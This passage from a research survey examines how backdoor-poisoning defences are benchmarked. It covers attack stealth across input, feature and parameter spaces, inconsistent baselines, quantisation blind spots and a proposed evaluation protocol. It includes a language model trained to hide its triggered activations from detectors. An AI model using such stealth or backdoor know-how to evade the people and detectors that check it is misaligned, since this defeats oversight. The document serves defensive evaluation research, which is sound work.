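Researchers most often test the BadNets and Blended attacks. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measures the traces that ten attacks leave in the inputs, representations and weights. The table shows four of these attacks on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 0.3% of the whole training set poisoned. Tajalli and colleagues computed the silhouette score on a t-SNE map. The distribution distance compares the representations of triggered and clean inputs along the directions that best separate them.

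| Attack | ASR | Silhouette score | Distribution distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.355 | 2.54 |
| Blended | 94.8% | 0.276 | 2.08 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 92.2% | 0.050 | 1.91 |
| Narcissus | 98.9% | −0.007 | 1.90 |

All four attacks work, but the two most popular, BadNets and Blended, separate poisoned from clean samples far more clearly. Evaluating a clustering defence on only those two is therefore an easy test. The distribution distance falls much less than the cluster separation from the top row to the bottom, so a detector that does not rely on two clusters may still find some sign of the other attacks.

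An attack that is hard to see in one space may be obvious in another. Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks by the size of their traces and compared the rankings within each dataset. The average rank correlation was −0.09 between input and feature space, −0.28 between input and parameter space, and 0.42 between feature and parameter space. The smallest traces came from a different attack in each space:

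- **BppAttack**, which slightly reduces the range of colours in an image, in input space
- **Adaptive-Patch** in feature space
- **Grond**, a clean-label attack that also limits changes to the weights, in parameter space

Abad and colleagues describe Grond as stealthy in all three spaces. In the newer measurements it is the most balanced attack, but its traces are near the 42nd percentile in its worst space. A benchmark that compares defences across the three spaces therefore needs several attacks, chosen to be hard to see in different spaces.

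### What beating an old baseline proves

When Qi and colleagues tested the Blended attack, Activation Clustering removed none of the poisoned images and SPECTRE removed 96.4%. A new detector that removed 80% would beat Activation Clustering but still do worse than SPECTRE, a method from 2021. SPECTRE alone is not a sufficient baseline either, because it failed against several attacks on GTSRB that other detectors caught.

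The same baseline can also score very differently in different papers. *RPP* (2026), which presents a detector of poisoned samples for imbalanced datasets, reports that Activation Clustering caught 91.7% of the Adaptive-Patch samples in one set of tests. Qi and colleagues had measured 0%. A new detector that caught 90% would look far better than Activation Clustering in one paper and slightly worse in the other. Differences in the network, the poisoning rate and the threshold could all contribute to the gap.

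Some newer baselines are no harder to beat than older ones. The table shows the share of poisoned samples each baseline caught in the same set of tests, then the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | BadNets | Adaptive-Patch | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 93.1%, 5.6% | 85.9%, 6.7% | 12.1%, 8.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 97.8%, 2.8% | 91.7%, 6.6% | 9.3%, 26.7% |
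| Confusion training | 93.9%, 8.7% | 84.0%, 4.3% | 22.1%, 17.5% |
| ASSET | 89.9%, 17.8% | 55.7%, 21.3% | 92.1%, 4.3% |

Of these four baselines, ASSET is by far the strongest against Narcissus and the weakest against Adaptive-Patch. Developers who compared their method with only one of them could make it look much better or worse.

The language-model experiments by Keenan and colleagues show the same effect. On a model trained to hide its triggered activations, their influence-based detector had an AUROC of 1.000. The autoencoder scored 0.365, Mahalanobis distance 0.660, Mahalanobis++ 0.853 and TED 0.910. The detector's lead over the autoencoder is about seven times its lead over TED.

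Some baselines have little in common with the method they are named after. *EntropyScan* (2026), which detects backdoors in vision-language models, uses a version of Activation Clustering as a baseline. The original method splits each class of a training set into clusters, whereas this version averages each model's activations over the image tokens, clusters the results from two models, and measures how well the clusters match the two models. A poor score for this version would be weak evidence about how well the original detector works.

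Some new detectors also use the oldest ones as components. Tamang averages the scores of Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, while *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, treats a sample as suspicious if either method flags it. Accepting either flag catches at least as many poisoned samples as the better detector alone, but it also includes the false alarms of both.

### Who compares with whom

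The table shows baselines from five papers published in 2025 and 2026. Keenan and colleagues appear twice because they used different baselines for images and text.

| Paper | Task | Clustering and spectral baselines | Other baselines include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amula and colleagues | Repair image classifiers | None in the main comparison | Fine-tuning, NAD, I-BAU, FT-SAM, MCL |
| Keenan and colleagues, images | Detect triggered inputs | None | ANP, Neural Cleanse, DDE, I-BAU, ABL, STRIP, TeCo |
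| Keenan and colleagues, text | Detect triggered prompts | None | Mahalanobis distance, Mahalanobis++, TED, autoencoder |
| *RPP* | Find poisoned training data | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures | ABL, confusion training, ASSET, SCALE-UP |
| Tamang | Find poisoned training data | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures | None in the results described above |
| *SCR* | Find poisoned training data | SCAn, SPECTRE | Beatrix, FLARE, confusion training |

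Some of these gaps are reasonable. Amula and colleagues, for example, repair a finished model, and a defender who has only that model cannot run Activation Clustering. They also divide repair methods into those that need only the model and clean data, those that also need the target class, and those that need the trigger. Their main comparison still includes NAD and MCL, which also work on representations.

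Missing comparisons are harder to justify when methods have similar requirements. Activation Clustering and SPECTRE both need a suspect training set and a network trained on it, so a developer who can run one can usually run the other, although SPECTRE also needs an estimate of how many samples are poisoned.

### The missing comparisons

The benchmark by Abad and colleagues covers many attacks and networks, but Spectral Signatures is its only feature-space method for cleaning training data. It leaves out Activation Clustering, SCAn, SPECTRE and Beatrix because the team wanted working code and broad coverage, and preferred methods from 2022 to 2024 unless an older one took a fundamentally different approach. Readers can use the benchmark to compare Spectral Signatures with parameter-space defences, but not to tell whether a better spectral detector would have changed the result.

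Tajalli and colleagues fill part of this gap by testing ten defences, including Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and FeatureRE, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They also leave out Activation Clustering, SCAn and Beatrix.

Keenan and colleagues compared their detector with Mahalanobis distance and TED on language models but not on images, although both methods work on image classifiers. Their image results therefore do not show whether measuring influence works better than checking activations. Their language results do not include Beatrix or any clustering or spectral detector.

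Comparisons between detectors and repair methods are even rarer, partly because the two groups report different measures. Tajalli and colleagues use F1 for most detectors, ASR for repair methods, and trigger size or an anomaly score for methods that reconstruct triggers, so readers cannot rank a detector with an F1 score of 0.9 against a repair method with an ASR of 4%.

Keenan and colleagues offer a way to convert them. They count a rejected clean input as an error and a rejected triggered input as a failed attack. Suppose a detector rejects a share *t* of the triggered inputs that would have succeeded and a share *f* of the clean inputs that the model would have classified correctly. Then

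ASR with the detector = (1 − t) × original ASR

clean accuracy with the detector = (1 − f) × original clean accuracy

For a model with an ASR of 90% and a clean accuracy of 93%, a detector with *t* = 95% and *f* = 5% gives an ASR of 4.5%, a clean accuracy of 88.4% and a DER of 0.904. A repair method that left an ASR of 4% and a clean accuracy of 91% would score 0.920. But a repaired model may still classify the patched plane correctly, while the detector can only reject it, so a fair comparison also needs robust accuracy, with every rejected input counted as wrong.

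### Transformers, large datasets and clean models

Most tests in the survey use ResNets, and their results may not carry over to vision transformers. For each of three networks, Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by their traces in feature space. The ResNet-18 ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.73 with the VGG16 ranking, but only 0.35 with the ranking for a small vision transformer. BadNets still worked every time on the transformer, but its silhouette score was 0.263, about half the 0.507 on ResNet-18.

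Some attacks barely work on the transformer even without a defence. WaNet's ASR fell from 98.5% on ResNet-18 to 22.1% on the transformer, and BppAttack's fell from 99.8% to 3.5%. In these cases, a low ASR after a defence is little evidence that the defence worked.

Changing the dataset can have the same effect. With 0.3% of the training set poisoned, Adaptive-Patch had an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 but 3% or less on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. Abad and colleagues also ran attacks that were weak even without a defence. On CIFAR-100 with a VGG-19, Blended had an average ASR of 37.0%.

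Most papers in the survey do not discuss how a defence affects a model without a backdoor, though it can reduce accuracy substantially. On clean CIFAR-100 data, the benchmark's networks averaged about 80% accuracy without a defence, compared with 69.1% after Spectral Signatures, 68.3% after NAD and 55.3% after Trap and Replace. Defenders usually don't know whether an attack has taken place, so they risk this loss whenever they use one of these methods.

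*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) is a better example because it tests its model detector on ten clean CIFAR-10 models, as well as ten attacked models for each of nine backdoors that send every class to one target. Ten is still a small sample, since a detector that raised no alarm on ten clean models could have a true false positive rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

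### Quantised models

Before deploying a model, companies often quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five defences at full precision (32 bits), with 8-bit weights and with simulated 4-bit weights. The defences were Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, STRIP and fine-pruning. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on GTSRB, and poisoned 10% of each training set with a BadNets patch.

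| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | ASR | Neural Cleanse | Other four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detects | All miss |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Misses | All miss |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | Misses | All miss |
| GTSRB | Full | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detects | All miss |
| GTSRB | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Misses | All miss |
| GTSRB | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detects | All miss |

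Pandey and Ye report that 8-bit quantisation reduced the detection rate of all five defences to 0%. The rate before quantisation was only 20%, or two detections in ten tests. Neural Cleanse made both, and the other four defences detected nothing even before quantisation.

Neural Cleanse may have failed for a technical reason. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the trigger it reconstructed for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit model, the size was 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye suggest that quantisation creates flat regions and jumps that mislead the gradient search. The identical sizes for all ten classes suggest that the search received no useful gradient. If so, the backdoor was no better hidden than before, and a search that does not use gradients might still find it.

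The results are even less informative about the clustering and spectral methods. In the published protocol, each defence receives the model and a clean dataset, so Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures have no poisoned samples to find. Pandey and Ye also turned Spectral Signatures into a test that flags whole models, although Tran and colleagues designed it to remove individual samples.

Quantisation matters less to a defender who cleans the training data, because they can train the network used for cleaning at full precision. It matters more for Beatrix, TED and other methods that use the activations of a deployed model. Pandey and Ye did not test any of these methods.

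They advise defenders to scan a model before quantising it. This would have caught both backdoors in their experiment, but they also cite attacks that stay dormant until someone quantises the model. A defender worried about such attacks has to test the model both before and after quantising it.

### The case for current practice

Computing time is the best justification for a short list of baselines. Each successful run in the main experiments by Abad and colleagues took about an hour and a half. Including preparation and failed attempts, the study used the full annual allocation of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Testing all 183 defences on the same scale would take about six years of computing.

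Shared results would reduce this burden. The first version of BackdoorBench, which Wu and colleagues released in 2022, included public results for 8,000 combinations of attack, defence, model, dataset and poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would report. Such a list would need regular checks, because Keenan and colleagues found errors in BackdoorBench's leaderboard. Shared models are more reliable than shared results because anyone can rerun a defence on them. Tajalli and colleagues published their backdoored ResNet-18 models and poisoned data for three datasets.

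Another good reason to leave out a baseline is that it assumes a different threat model, though a table could include such baselines and state what each one requires.

Abad and colleagues used default settings, which suit a defender who does not know the attack and so cannot tune a method against it. Using defaults also prevents researchers from tuning their own method but not its rivals. However, developers usually choose defaults on a particular network and dataset, so a benchmark with a similar network and dataset favours their method. The guidelines by Abad and colleagues also allow tuning if every defence gets the same effort. Such tuning would show how much of a gap between defences comes from their settings.

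### A protocol for a fair comparison

A fair comparison should group defences by what the defender has access to and include strong baselines in each group. The following selection would cover the main approaches.

| What the defender has | Minimum baselines | Additional measures |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect training data | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn, SPECTRE, confusion training, ASSET | Elimination and sacrifice rates |
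| A finished model to repair | Fine-tuning, NAD, FST, I-BAU | Accuracy lost on a clean model |
| A finished model to accept or reject | Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, UNICORN | AUROC over clean and backdoored models |
| A running model and its inputs | Mahalanobis distance, Beatrix, TED, STRIP, the influence-based detector | Detection rate at a fixed false positive rate |

The experiment could then proceed as follows:

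1. Train one shared set of backdoored models with BadNets, TaCT, BppAttack, Adaptive-Patch, Narcissus and Grond. These include common attacks and attacks that are hard to see in each of the three spaces.
2. Use CIFAR-10 and a dataset with at least 100 classes, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and three random seeds.
3. Poison a small minority of the target class in one version and a majority in another. State the poisoning rate for both the target class and the whole training set.
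4. Measure the ASR without a defence. Report attacks below 60% separately, since a defence has little to remove.
5. Train at least 59 clean models for the model detectors. With no false alarms on 59 models, the true false positive rate is below 5% at 95% confidence.
6. Run each defence with its default settings, and again after giving every defence the same time for tuning on attacks that are not in the test.
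7. Set detection thresholds on trusted data, for example at a false positive rate of 5%, before using any triggered inputs.
8. Report ASR, clean accuracy, robust accuracy and running time for every defence that removes poison, repairs a model or rejects inputs. Give the average and the spread across seeds.
9. Repeat the tests on 8-bit models for defences that run after deployment.
10. Design an adaptive attack against the central assumption of each new defence.
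11. Publish the models, the list of poisoned samples and the raw scores.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* shows what the adaptive attack might look like. Its detector relies on backdoor features being different from the natural features of the target class. The attack therefore uses "dog" as the target class and blends a different random crop of a dog's face into each poisoned image as the trigger.

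The shared set in steps 1 to 3 contains 144 backdoored models. At an hour and a half per run, testing one defence once on all of them would take nine days, not counting tuning or the adaptive attack. The runs could be split across several graphics cards.

Running the full design on ImageNet-1K would take too much compute. It would be better to run every defence on it with one network and two attacks that work there, such as BadNets and Blended, than to test only the defences that did best on smaller datasets. Testing only those would save time, but in the benchmark by Abad and colleagues it would have discarded MetaSift, the best defence on ImageNet-1K.
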